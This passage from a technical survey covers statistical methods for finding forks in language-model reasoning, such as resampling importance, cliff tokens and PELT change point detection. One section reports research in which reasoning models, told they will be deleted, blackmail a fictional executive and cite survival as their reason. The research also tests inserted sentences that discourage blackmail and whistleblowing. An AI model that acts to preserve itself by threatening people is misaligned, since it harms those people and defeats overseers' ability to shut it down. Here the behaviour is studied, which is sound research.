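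The order of the two distributions also affects the score. In Rios-Sialer's order, sentence 1 would score 0.49 instead of 0.83, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the formulas match.

#### Counterfactual importance

When the model continues from just before a sentence, it often writes much the same sentence again. Those continuations say little about what would have happened without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the continuations whose first sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning from the original:

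$$I_{\text{counterfactual}}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{outcome} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\, o_{i+1}\big)$$

The symbol $\not\approx$ means "not similar". To measure similarity, they converted both sentences into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. They counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data.

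In the example, suppose that 40 of the 100 continuations from before sentence 1 begin with a plan to check for a change of monarch. The other 60 begin differently, perhaps with "The monarch is the British head of state", and 12 of those 60 answer "King Charles". The distribution without the sentence is then 20% "King Charles" and 80% other answers, and the score rises from 0.83 to 1.91.

For sentence 2, the model nearly always generates the same thing. Suppose that only 4 of 100 continuations begin with something different, and 2 of those 4 give the answer "King Charles". The score is 1.08, which looks substantial but depends on only four texts. If 3 of them gave that answer, the score would be 0.34, and if only 1 did, it would be 2.08. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with few different replacements, for example fewer than 10. Du and colleagues make the same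 criticism.

They differ more in how they define importance than in the arithmetic. If replacements with the same meaning lead to the same outcomes as the original, resampling importance is at most the counterfactual importance multiplied by the share of replacements that differ in meaning. For sentence 2, that share is 4%, so resampling importance must be close to zero no matter how much the sentence's content matters. This bound is hard to reconcile with a remark in the appendix of *Thought Anchors* that resampling importance may overestimate sentences that keep coming back in similar form. Apart from sampling noise, it should underestimate them.

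The filter can also miss forking tokens. "The current year is 2021" and "The current year is 2024" differ by one token, and an embedding model may well give them a similarity above 0.8. The filter would then treat the change of year as a difference in wording and discard the comparison that reveals the fork. A fixed cut-off at the median is somewhat arbitrary, because it makes about half of all replacements "different" by construction. Reading some of the pairs on either side of the cut-off would show whether it separates meanings in the text being studied.

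#### Advantage

The fourth measure comes from reinforcement learning, where the advantage of an action is the amount by which it improves on the average result from the same situation. Du and colleagues apply it to reasoning steps. They choose a reward, which is 1 if a finished text meets some condition and 0 if it doesn't. $V(s)$ is the expected reward when the model continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after it has added the step $a$. The advantage is

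$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the condition is a particular answer $y$, this is $o_{i+1}(y) - o_i(y)$, the change in that answer's probability. For "King Charles", the change is +0.45 for sentence 1 and +0.02 for sentence 2.

Du and colleagues use two conditions. The first is that the answer is correct, and the second is that it matches the answer in the base path, whether right or wrong. They call the advantage under the second condition *self-advantage*. A false step in a text with a wrong answer can thus have a negative advantage for correctness and a positive self-advantage.

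A step that the model would always recover has an advantage of zero, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model has to work out each part, and a wrong value might lead to a wrong answer. But if it gets every part right whenever it continues, no single step changes its chance of success. Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because the step contributes nothing that wasn't already predictable. That is reasonable for finding where a text could have gone another way, but it makes zero advantage ambiguous for finding what the answer depends on, because a useless remark gets the same score as a necessary calculation that the model would always make.

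*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same subtraction to Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. For each version of a résumé, the researchers collected 500 reasoning texts and continued each one only once from every sentence, then averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings. With one résumé, writing "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" decisions by 7.5 percentage points. With another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time, but it had a tiny effect of its own because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

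#### Choosing between them

| Measure | Sentence 1 (plan) | Sentence 2 (fact) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer importance | 0 | 2.31 |
| Resampling importance | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Counterfactual importance | 1.91 | 1.08, from 4 continuations |
| Advantage for "King Charles" | +0.45 | +0.02 |

Advantage is the easiest measure to interpret when locating a fork on a base path, because it is in units of probability and shows whether the sentence helped or hurt. If several answers matter, total variation distance between $o_i$ and $o_{i+1}$ is a good substitute because it covers all of them at once and can't become infinite, though like KL divergence it has no sign.

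Counterfactual importance measures how the chance of an outcome would have changed if the model had said something with a different meaning. It corresponds to the effect of exchanging a token, while advantage corresponds to movement along the path. As with tokens, advantage equals counterfactual importance multiplied by the share of replacements that differ in meaning. In the example, 60% of the replacements for sentence 1 differ in meaning, and the chance of "King Charles" is 95% with the original and 20% with those replacements. Counterfactual importance is therefore 0.75, and the advantage is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

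### Plans and calculations in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues tested these ideas on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason. They had it attempt each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, ten times. They chose 10 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect text for each. They then sampled 100 continuations from every sentence in these 20 texts, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

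GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by their function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 15% and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14%. The analysis left out the end of each text, where more than 98% of the continuations already gave the same answer.

Calculations ranked highest by forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of uncertainty ranked above calculations and recalled facts by counterfactual importance. The invented example showed the same reversal, and the explanation is probably the same. A calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but an earlier decision often made that calculation inevitable. Consistent with this, resampling changed the meaning of plans and expressions of uncertainty more often than it changed the meaning of calculations.

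The ranking was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but that test used the same 10 problems. The model was also undecided on these problems, which makes forks easier to find than on typical ones. A sentence's position also affects its importance, because a sentence near the end has little left to change. Sentences stating the final answer came about 90% of the way through on average and had the lowest counterfactual importance.

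#### The base-16 problem

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. The obvious answer is 5 × 4 = 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model began with the obvious method, and its chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 12 it correctly wrote that it should check for a leading zero, but its chance rose sharply only at sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal first. It then calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so takes 19 binary digits. It didn't suggest that the discrepancy came from leading zeros until sentence 66.

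Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model still had to do the conversion. The answer required the calculations that followed, but once the model had written sentence 13, it was likely to do them.

Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote at this point. Two led to a correct answer. One of these again proposed converting to decimal, and the other proposed converting "step by step". The other three, including a proposal to convert the first few digits straight to binary, led to a wrong answer. Each is a single continuation, so the five illustrate the fork but don't measure it. They suggest that the choice of method mattered, but a sentence-level map can't show at which word the method was settled.

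#### Attention as a cheaper signal

Sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes a lot of compute, and Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs that a sentence is important. At each token, the model's attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Some heads, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Those sentences were mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks.

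To compare this with resampling, they measured how much each sentence affected later ones. The effect of $S_i$ on a later sentence is the chance that the model writes something similar to it after $S_i$, minus the chance that it does so after a replacement with a different meaning. For example, in a problem about counting digits in page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the chance that the model would go through its steps again.

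The rank correlation between receiver-head scores and these effects averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 texts. A third method blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the predicted tokens in later sentences changed. Its results had an average correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, rising to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five sentences apart.

Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the resampling results are noisy and the methods measure different things. For example, blocking attention isolates direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. The consistent sign suggests that the methods detect some of the same effects. But a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so attention measurements can't replace a map made by resampling.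 The comparison also covers only effects on later sentences, not on the final answer.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer another alternative that takes little compute. They delete each sentence in turn, have the model read the shortened text once, and record how much less probable each later sentence becomes. On five datasets, this method predicted the model's behaviour better than the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*.

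Wei and colleagues deliberately analyze only the one text at hand. Deleting a sentence may make the original wording of the next one much less probable, even if every new continuation would still reach the same answer. The method can help explain how the sentences in one text depend on each other, but it doesn't estimate an outcome distribution.

### Removing an idea from the rest of the text

Counterfactual importance only requires the replacement itself to differ in meaning. If the model leaves out "Elizabeth II died in 2022" but writes "the late Queen" two sentences later, the idea is back, and the continuation still counts as one without it. *Thought Branches*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, introduces a measure called *resilience* to deal with this. The procedure is as follows:

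1. Cut off the text just before the sentence and have the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, cut off the text just before *that* sentence and have the model continue again.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea came back. Macar and colleagues then calculate a stricter version of counterfactual importance, which they call *counterfactual++ importance*. It uses only those continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears at any later position $j$:

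$$I_{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{outcome} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\big\|\, o_{i+1}\big)$$

#### Stated reasons for blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from research at the AI company Anthropic. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that the company will delete it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their chains of thought contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

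To test whether such a sentence is the reason for the threat, the researchers collected 20 texts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the deletion to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes at an even split, this would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 continuations. Inserting extra sentences about self-preservation also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Plans had high counterfactual++ importance, but ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly similar across the categories.

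Macar and colleagues conclude that the stated wish to survive looks more like a rationalization than a cause of the blackmail. They call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive, because a model's internal processes may differ from what it writes. Another reason for caution is that the prompt tells the model to analyze what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and this instruction remains when the sentence about survival is removed. The experiment therefore shows that *writing* the reason makes little difference, but it doesn't show whether the threat of deletion matters.

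Plans score high partly because of how counterfactual++ importance selects continuations. It excludes every continuation in which the idea returns. If the idea is a plan to threaten the executive by email, the model never writes anything like that plan again in the remaining continuations, so few of them could end in blackmail. This doesn't undermine the result for self-preservation, because such selection would tend to raise a score.

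### Replacements from the model and replacements by hand

Earlier studies often tested a reasoning step by writing a different one and inserting it into the text. This is quicker than waiting for the model to produce a suitable alternative. Macar and colleagues call such an edit *off-policy*, because the model would probably not have written that sentence there. A replacement is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text.

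The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They tried to discourage the behaviour by inserting sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took the others from other models' texts or from other texts by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the chosen position many times and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

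Most of the off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some target sentences they eliminated the behaviour. The first insertions were at the five most important positions in each text, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

In their 2026 slides on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues explain the difference by error correction. A sentence from elsewhere doesn't fit the text before it, so the model tends to ignore or overwrite it, as if it were irrelevant or someone else had written it. One of the handwritten sentences was a question about the potential consequences of "this action", placed just after the model had said it would list the emails in order. The model replied that it might misjudge how urgent an email was, and went on as before. By contrast, the model's own "However,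 that's speculative" cast doubt on something specific, the far-fetched idea just before it about getting hold of a passcode. The model then dropped that idea and considered writing to the board.

A sentence can be a mismatch with the text even when its individual words are probable. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than on-policy ones.

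They also classified what the model did right after each insertion and repeated this for problems from MATH. In the cases not shown in the table, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
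| Same model, another text | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others, but it changed its plan only slightly more often after them. These figures cover only the next 128 characters. If error correction explains the gap in final outcomes, much of the correction must happen later, when the model returns to its original plan.

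In maths, the handwritten sentences prompted a change of plan most often, and the model ignored the on-policy sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. "Check the sign" makes sense after almost any calculation, whereas a doubt about a strategy has to fit that particular strategy. So the finding that handwritten edits are weak applies to decisions of this kind and may not carry over to every task.

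Another limitation of the comparison is that researchers can insert a handwritten expression of doubt anywhere, but filtering can yield an on-policy one only where the model sometimes expresses doubt by itself. Some of the difference may therefore come from where the researchers could make the replacement, not from the wording.

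## Telling a fork from sampling noise

Every measure of importance compares two outcome distributions, which researchers can only estimate. The two estimates will nearly always differ, even if the token being tested changed nothing. A difference is evidence of a fork only if it is larger than sampling alone would plausibly produce.

### How much an estimate wobbles

Suppose the true chance of "King Charles" at some position is $p$, and a researcher samples $N$ continuations there. The share that give this answer will vary from one batch to the next, typically by about one standard error:

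$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Comparing two neighbouring positions involves two batches, each with its own error. If the true chance is the same at both, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single batch. The table gives values for $p = 0.5$, where the noise is greatest. The last column gives the approximate size of the largest drop expected between neighbours in a 300-token text if the true chance stayed at one half throughout.

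| Continuations per position | Standard error of one estimate | Standard error of a difference | Biggest drop by chance in 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.158 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.088 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.14 |

With 20 continuations per position, a fall from 70% to 25% in a single token may be sampling noise. The noise shrinks as the outcome's probability $p$ approaches 0 or 1. With 64 continuations, the standard error is 0.038 at $p = 0.9$ and zero at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. Most false alarms therefore come from stretches where the outcome is still uncertain, which is also where a researcher would look for forks.

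These formulas assume that continuations are independent draws. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues checked this by splitting 1,000 continuations per token into separate groups and comparing the groups' estimates. The differences were 0.98 to 1.01 times as large as expected from independent draws.

A map built by forcing each candidate token separately is less noisy, because the researcher doesn't leave the choice of the next token to chance. If $\tilde p_w$ is the rescaled probability of token $w$ and $S$ is the number of continuations per token, the standard error for one outcome is

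$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_w \tilde p_w^{\,2}\,\frac{o_{t,w}(1-o_{t,w})}{S}}$$

In the earlier example with the years 2021, 2024 and 2022, this gives 0.037 for 90 continuations in total. Sampling 90 continuations without forcing a token would give 0.052.

When there are several possible answers, researchers often use total variation distance to compare answer distributions. This distance can't be negative, so noise pushes it up on average. With 30 continuations per position, two estimates of the same even split between two answers will be about 0.10 apart on average. For five equally likely answers, the average is about 0.21. Noise alone would push the distance above a fixed threshold of 0.15 at about a quarter of positions with two answers and at well over half with five.

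*Forking Fast* defines a forking point as a position where the total variation distance between its outcome distribution and the next position's exceeds 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. Even with 200 continuations per position, if the outcome is evenly split between two answers and only one next token is likely, noise alone will push the distance above 0.10 at about 4% of positions, but above 0.15 at only about 0.2%. Some of the forks found at the 0.10 threshold could therefore be noise.

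### A threshold for each token

The simplest kind of test examines one token at a time. Ko and colleagues used such a test to define cliff tokens. Let $\hat p_t$ be the share of correct answers among $N$ continuations of the text up to and including token $t$. The procedure is:

1. Estimate $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ from separate batches of continuations.
2. Calculate the standard error of their difference from the two estimates.
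3. Call token $t$ a cliff token if the drop exceeds 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors:

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t \;>\; 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

The 0.1 is a minimum effect size, so the rule excludes smaller drops even when they are real. The second term allows for sampling noise. If the true drop is exactly 0.1, the estimated drop exceeds the threshold about 5% of the time. With 64 continuations, the threshold ranges from 0.18, when the chance of success falls to zero, to 0.24, when the two estimates lie on either side of one half.

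The test assumes that each batch is large enough for its error to be approximately normally distributed. It assumes nothing about the rest of the text, so it can detect a drop in the chance of a correct answer even if the drop reverses at the next token. But it detects only drops in that chance, so it would miss a token that switched the model from one wrong answer to another.

Suppose the true chance of a correct answer is one half both before and after a token. Each batch of 64 then contains about 32 correct answers, and the difference between two batches has a standard deviation of 5.7. The rule flags the token if the second batch has at least 16 fewer correct answers than the first. This false alarm happens at about 0.3% of positions, or slightly less than once per 300-token text on average. If the true chance is 0.9 throughout, the rate falls to about 0.02%, or one false alarm in roughly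 18 such texts.

### The cliff-token study

Ko and colleagues applied this rule to seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (three from Qwen3, three from Llama 3 and one from Gemma 3). Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems: 100 from GSM1K (school word problems), 100 from MATH500 (competition problems) and 30 from AIME 2025 (a harder competition). The researchers kept all 1,610 solutions, right or wrong, as base paths. They sampled 64 continuations from every token, stopping early if the chance of success stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

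In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 3, 7 and 13. It wrote "2 \* 2 \* 7 \* 7 \* 13", with a second 7 in place of the 3. The chance of a correct answer fell sharply at the mistaken 7, and the model answered 22 instead of 25.

The rule found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the texts. Of these texts, 47.2% had more than one cliff token, and 32.4% still ended in the correct answer. In six of the seven models, cliff tokens were more common in incorrect texts than in correct ones. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest Llama model. In 52.5% of its incorrect texts, the chance of success never reached 0.18, so no drop could have been large enough to count as a cliff.

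The number of cliff tokens depends heavily on the minimum effect size. The last column of this table gives the expected number of false alarms among 300 tokens if the true chance stays at one half.

| Minimum effect size | Drop needed | Cliff tokens found | False alarms in 300 undecided tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18–0.24 | 709 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.29–0.34 | 202 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.40–0.43 | 120 | under 0.001 |
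| 0.4 | 0.50–0.52 | 80 | practically 0 |

Ko and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 because a stricter one missed many tokens that clearly triggered failures. But more than two thirds of their cliff tokens disappear at 0.2, and these are the ones that noise could most easily produce. The study found 0.44 cliff tokens per text on average, fewer than the false alarms expected from 300 undecided tokens. The count alone therefore can't rule out that most cliff tokens are false alarms. It doesn't show that they are, because most texts are not undecided for that long.

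#### The re-test

Ko and colleagues therefore sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token in each text. They compared *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, at the two positions. Since pass@1 is the chance of success, the difference between the two pass@1 values is a fresh estimate of the drop.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, pass@1 across 21 incorrect texts was 0.60 before the token and 0.23 after it, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.23 to 0.50. Noise in the original estimates can't explain this gap. Across all seven models on GSM1K and MATH500, the interval excluded zero in 10 of 14 cases. One of the four exceptions was Qwen3-4B on GSM1K, where pass@1 was 0.38 before the token and 0.36 after it, but this case had only four texts.

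The researchers also emphasize that pass@64 was 1.0 in every setting when they resampled before the cliff token, and 0.86 on average when they resampled after it. The 1.0 is unsurprising, because a token can only qualify as a cliff if the estimated chance of success just before it is at least 0.18. Even if the true chance were 0.10, 64 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one.

The re-test also suggests how noisy the original estimates were. The fresh drop in pass@1 averaged about 0.23 over the 242 incorrect texts. It averaged only about 0.11 over the 116 correct texts, although every one of these tokens had originally shown a drop of at least 0.18. Selecting for large drops favours tokens where noise exaggerated the drop, so a fresh estimate will usually be smaller. Some of the tokens may have had no effect.

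The average fresh drop, over correct and incorrect texts together, was about 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B but only about 0.08 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's small drop is consistent with the earlier observation that nearly half of its cliff tokens had a probability above 0.99 and so couldn't have caused a large drop. The Llama results are good evidence of real forks, but many of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens are probably not real forks.

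When Ko and colleagues compared only every fourth position, they found just 40.7% of the cliff tokens. They say this is because the chance of success often recovers within a few tokens. Noise would also produce this pattern, because an estimate that is too low by accident at one position will usually be back to normal at the next.

### Testing many positions at once

A text of 300 tokens requires about 300 tests, so if each test is wrong 5% of the time, they would give about 15 false alarms. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 300 tests may be wrong only 0.017% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole text below 5%.

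Stricter tests miss more real forks. The next table compares three rules, each using 64 continuations per position. The last column gives the chance of detecting a token that lowers the true chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4.

| Rule | Drop needed near one half | False alarms in 300 undecided tokens | Chance of detecting the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test, uncorrected | 0.15 | 14 | 72% |
| Cliff-token rule | 0.24 | 0.9 | 31% |
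| Bonferroni correction | 0.32 | 0.04 | 8% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions, rather than the chance of having any. The researcher calculates a p-value for each position, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing changed. Then they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than $q \cdot i/m$, where $i$ is its rank, $m$ is the number of positions, and $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. They flag that position and all those ranked before it.

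This helps when there are many real effects. If a text has only one fork, though, the fork's p-value has to fall below about $q/m$, which is nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

### Pooling neighbouring positions with PELT

Outcome distributions usually stay about the same for many tokens, so a researcher can pool samples from neighboring positions instead of testing each token separately. If the distribution is constant for ten positions on each side of a fork, the researcher can compare 640 continuations with 640 instead of 64 with 64. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.088 to 0.028, and a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 becomes about seven standard errors.

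The researcher doesn't know in advance where the constant stretches begin and end. PELT (short for "pruned exact linear time") is an algorithm that finds them. It works as follows:

1. For any stretch of positions, add up how many continuations reached each outcome. If $K_k$ of the $N$ continuations in the stretch reached outcome $k$, the cost of the stretch is

$$C = -\sum_k K_k \ln\frac{K_k}{N}$$

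2. For any division of the text into stretches, add up their costs and add a penalty $\lambda$ for each boundary.
3. Find the division with the lowest total. The algorithm saves time by discarding boundaries that can no longer be part of the best solution.

The cost is low when one outcome dominates a stretch and high when a stretch mixes positions with different distributions. It is called a binomial cost when there are two outcomes and a multinomial cost when there are more.

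For example, suppose we sample 50 continuations at each of four successive positions, and 25, 27, 44 and 46 of them give "King Charles". The negative log-likelihood is 120.4 if the four positions form a single segment. Splitting them in the middle reduces it to 69.2 + 32.5 = 101.7. With a penalty of 6, PELT keeps the boundary because the reduction of 18.7 exceeds the penalty. If the counts were 24, 26, 28 and 27, the same split would reduce the negative log-likelihood by only 0.25, and PELT would reject it.

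#### Setting the penalty and the minimum effect

Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per reasoning step and used a binomial cost to look for steps that changed the chance of an answer. To choose the penalty, they simulated 1,000 series in which the true chance never changed, for each combination of model and dataset. They then took the smallest penalty that produced a boundary in no more than 2% of these series. The penalties ranged from 5 to 8 and were higher for longer texts, which have more places for a false boundary.

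With enough data, even a trivial change at a boundary becomes statistically certain, so Du and colleagues required a 95% probability that the jump was larger than 0.1. They calculated this from the pooled counts on both sides, assuming beforehand that all values of the true chance were equally likely. Of 17,310 boundaries, 10,061 met this requirement.

They also discarded any boundary that could be moved by one or more steps and fit almost as well (within 2 units of cost), because the data didn't tie that jump to a single step. This left 7,563 boundaries, with a median jump of 0.31.

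Pooling helps less with this last check. Continuations from distant positions can show that a change happened, but only those from the disputed position can show which side of the boundary it belongs on. For a drop from 0.6 to 0.4, 64 continuations at that position give the correct side an average log-likelihood advantage of about 5 nats, while 20 give it only 1.6. A map with few continuations per position may therefore establish that a fork exists without identifying the token.

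#### How well it works

Du and colleagues used simulated series with one jump or none to compare their method with separate tests, which also required a jump of more than 0.1. The ranges cover four combinations of model and thinking mode.

| Method | Flat series with a false detection | Jump of 0.15 found | Jump of 0.2 found | Jump of 0.3 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PELT with both checks | 0.01–0.04% | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% |
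| Separate tests | 14–25% | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% |
| Separate tests, Benjamini–Hochberg | at most 0.2% | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% |

The simulated series had exactly the shape that PELT assumes, so this comparison favours it. In a second comparison, on real texts, the researchers randomly split the 50 continuations at each step into two halves, ran each method on one half and checked its findings on the other. About 97% to 99% of PELT's findings held up, compared with only 10% to 36% of those from the separate tests. PELT's jumps were nearly as large in the other half, while the direction of the changes found by the separate tests agreed, in some settings, little more than half the time.

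PELT's main weakness is gradual change. If the chance of an answer rises steadily over five steps, PELT has to approximate the rise with abrupt jumps, and in simulations it attributed the whole rise to a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that between 2% and 13% of real series contain such gradual changes, with the highest figure for a model in thinking mode. Their set-up also required each stretch between changes to be at least two steps long, so PELT could never detect a change that reversed immediately, as it would with cliff tokens that recover at once.

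#### Several outcomes, and a software bug

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues used PELT with a multinomial cost to help smooth noisy maps. They chose the penalty by how well the fitted map predicted held-out continuations. This suits smoothing but doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate, so anyone claiming that a fork exists should calibrate the penalty on flat series instead.

The multinomial cost requires whole counts, but a map built by forcing each candidate token separately contains weighted averages. *Forking Fast* solves this by repeatedly drawing a candidate token in proportion to its probability and then drawing one of that token's continuations.

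The researchers also found a bug in *ruptures*, a widely used Python library for change point detection. If a user supplies a cost function that doesn't inherit from the library's base class, the library replaces it with a least-squares cost without warning. The program still returns change points, but they may be wrong because the penalty is no longer on the right scale. In the flat example above, with counts of 24, 26, 28 and 27, splitting the series reduces the least-squares cost of the counts by 6.25. With a penalty of 6, the program would then accept a boundary that it would easily reject using the correct cost. Running the code on simulated flat series would reveal the problem.

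### Bayesian change point detection

The 2024 study of GPT-3.5 used a different method. Bigelow and colleagues had few tools available for series with several outcomes, so they first reduced each map to a single number per position:

1. Measure how far the outcome distribution has moved from its starting point, $y_t = d(o_0, o_t)$. For $d$ they used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.
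2. Model the series $y_t$ as a sequence of segments, each a straight line with its own height and slope, plus random noise.
3. Use a program called BEAST to draw many possible versions of this model, varying the number and position of the change points. Versions that fit the data better come up more often.
4. Let $m$ be the number of change points. Conclude that the text has at least one if $p(m \ge 1 \mid y)\,/\,p(m = 0 \mid y)$ is greater than 9, which means a probability above 90%.

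The share of draws with a change point at position $t$ also gives the probability that the change happened there. Because the segments can slope, the method can represent slow drift without inserting a false fork, unlike PELT, whose segments are constant.

Bigelow and colleagues call the ratio in step 4 a Bayes factor, but it is the posterior odds. A Bayes factor would divide these by the odds before seeing the data. If a program starts by treating every number of change points from 0 to 10 as equally likely, the odds already favour at least one change by 10 to 1. A final ratio of 9 would then give a Bayes factor of 0.9, which is slight evidence against a change.

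Reducing the map to one distance also discards information. Suppose "King Charles" starts at 50%, jumps to 90% and later falls to 10%. The distance from the start is 0.57 at both 90% and 10%, so the largest fork, the drop from 90% to 10%, doesn't change $y_t$. Any error in the estimate of $o_0$ also affects every later distance, so it makes sense to sample many more continuations at the start than elsewhere.

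Flat maps caused a further problem because BEAST rescales each series before analyzing it, which can magnify tiny fluctuations in a nearly flat series until they look like change points. To prevent this, Bigelow and colleagues adjusted a noise setting by hand and added random noise with a variance of 0.03 to the series. This seems to have worked for the flattest maps, since the method found no change points in CoinFlip. But the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, which could hide smaller forks.

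They also tried the sum of absolute differences and KL divergence, and kept Euclidean distance because its results best matched the changes they could see in the maps. Euclidean distance is less sensitive to forks where the probability spreads over many answers than to forks where it moves to a single one. If 40 percentage points move from one answer to another, the Euclidean distance is 0.57. If the same 40 points spread evenly over eight other answers, it is 0.42. Total variation distance is 0.40 in both cases.

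### Detecting on one half and confirming on the other

The split-half test of Du and colleagues and the re-test of Ko and colleagues both avoid judging a fork by the same data that drew attention to it. A researcher can use this idea for any map:

1. Before looking at the results, decide which outcome matters and how small a change would still be of interest, for example 0.1.
2. Divide the continuations at each position randomly into halves A and B.
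3. Run change point detection on half A. Set the penalty with simulated flat series that have the same length and the same number of continuations per position as half A.
4. For each candidate, use half B to compare the outcomes just before and just after the token. If there are several candidates, correct for that number of tests rather than for the length of the text.
5. Report the change measured in half B with its 95% interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

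Suppose we sample 100 continuations at each position in a 300-token text and use half A to pick one candidate token. In half B, 27 of 50 continuations give "King Charles" before the token and 42 of 50 after it. The change is 0.84 − 0.54 = 0.30, with a standard error of 0.087 and a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.47. The change is real and probably larger than 0.1, but its exact size is uncertain.

Sampling more continuations at just these two positions would settle the question. With 400 new ones at each, the interval would shrink to about 0.06 on either side of the estimate. That adds 800 continuations to the 30,000 already in the map. A researcher who plans for this step can use the whole original map to detect forks and only the new continuations to confirm them.

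The limit set by the token's own probability provides another check, which requires no extra sampling. If the model gave the token in this example a probability of 0.95, the true change could be at most 0.05, and even the lower end of the interval would be above that limit. The researcher should then look for a mismatch between the sampling settings and the probabilities, or an error in how answers were extracted, before calling the token a fork.

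## Cutting the cost of a map

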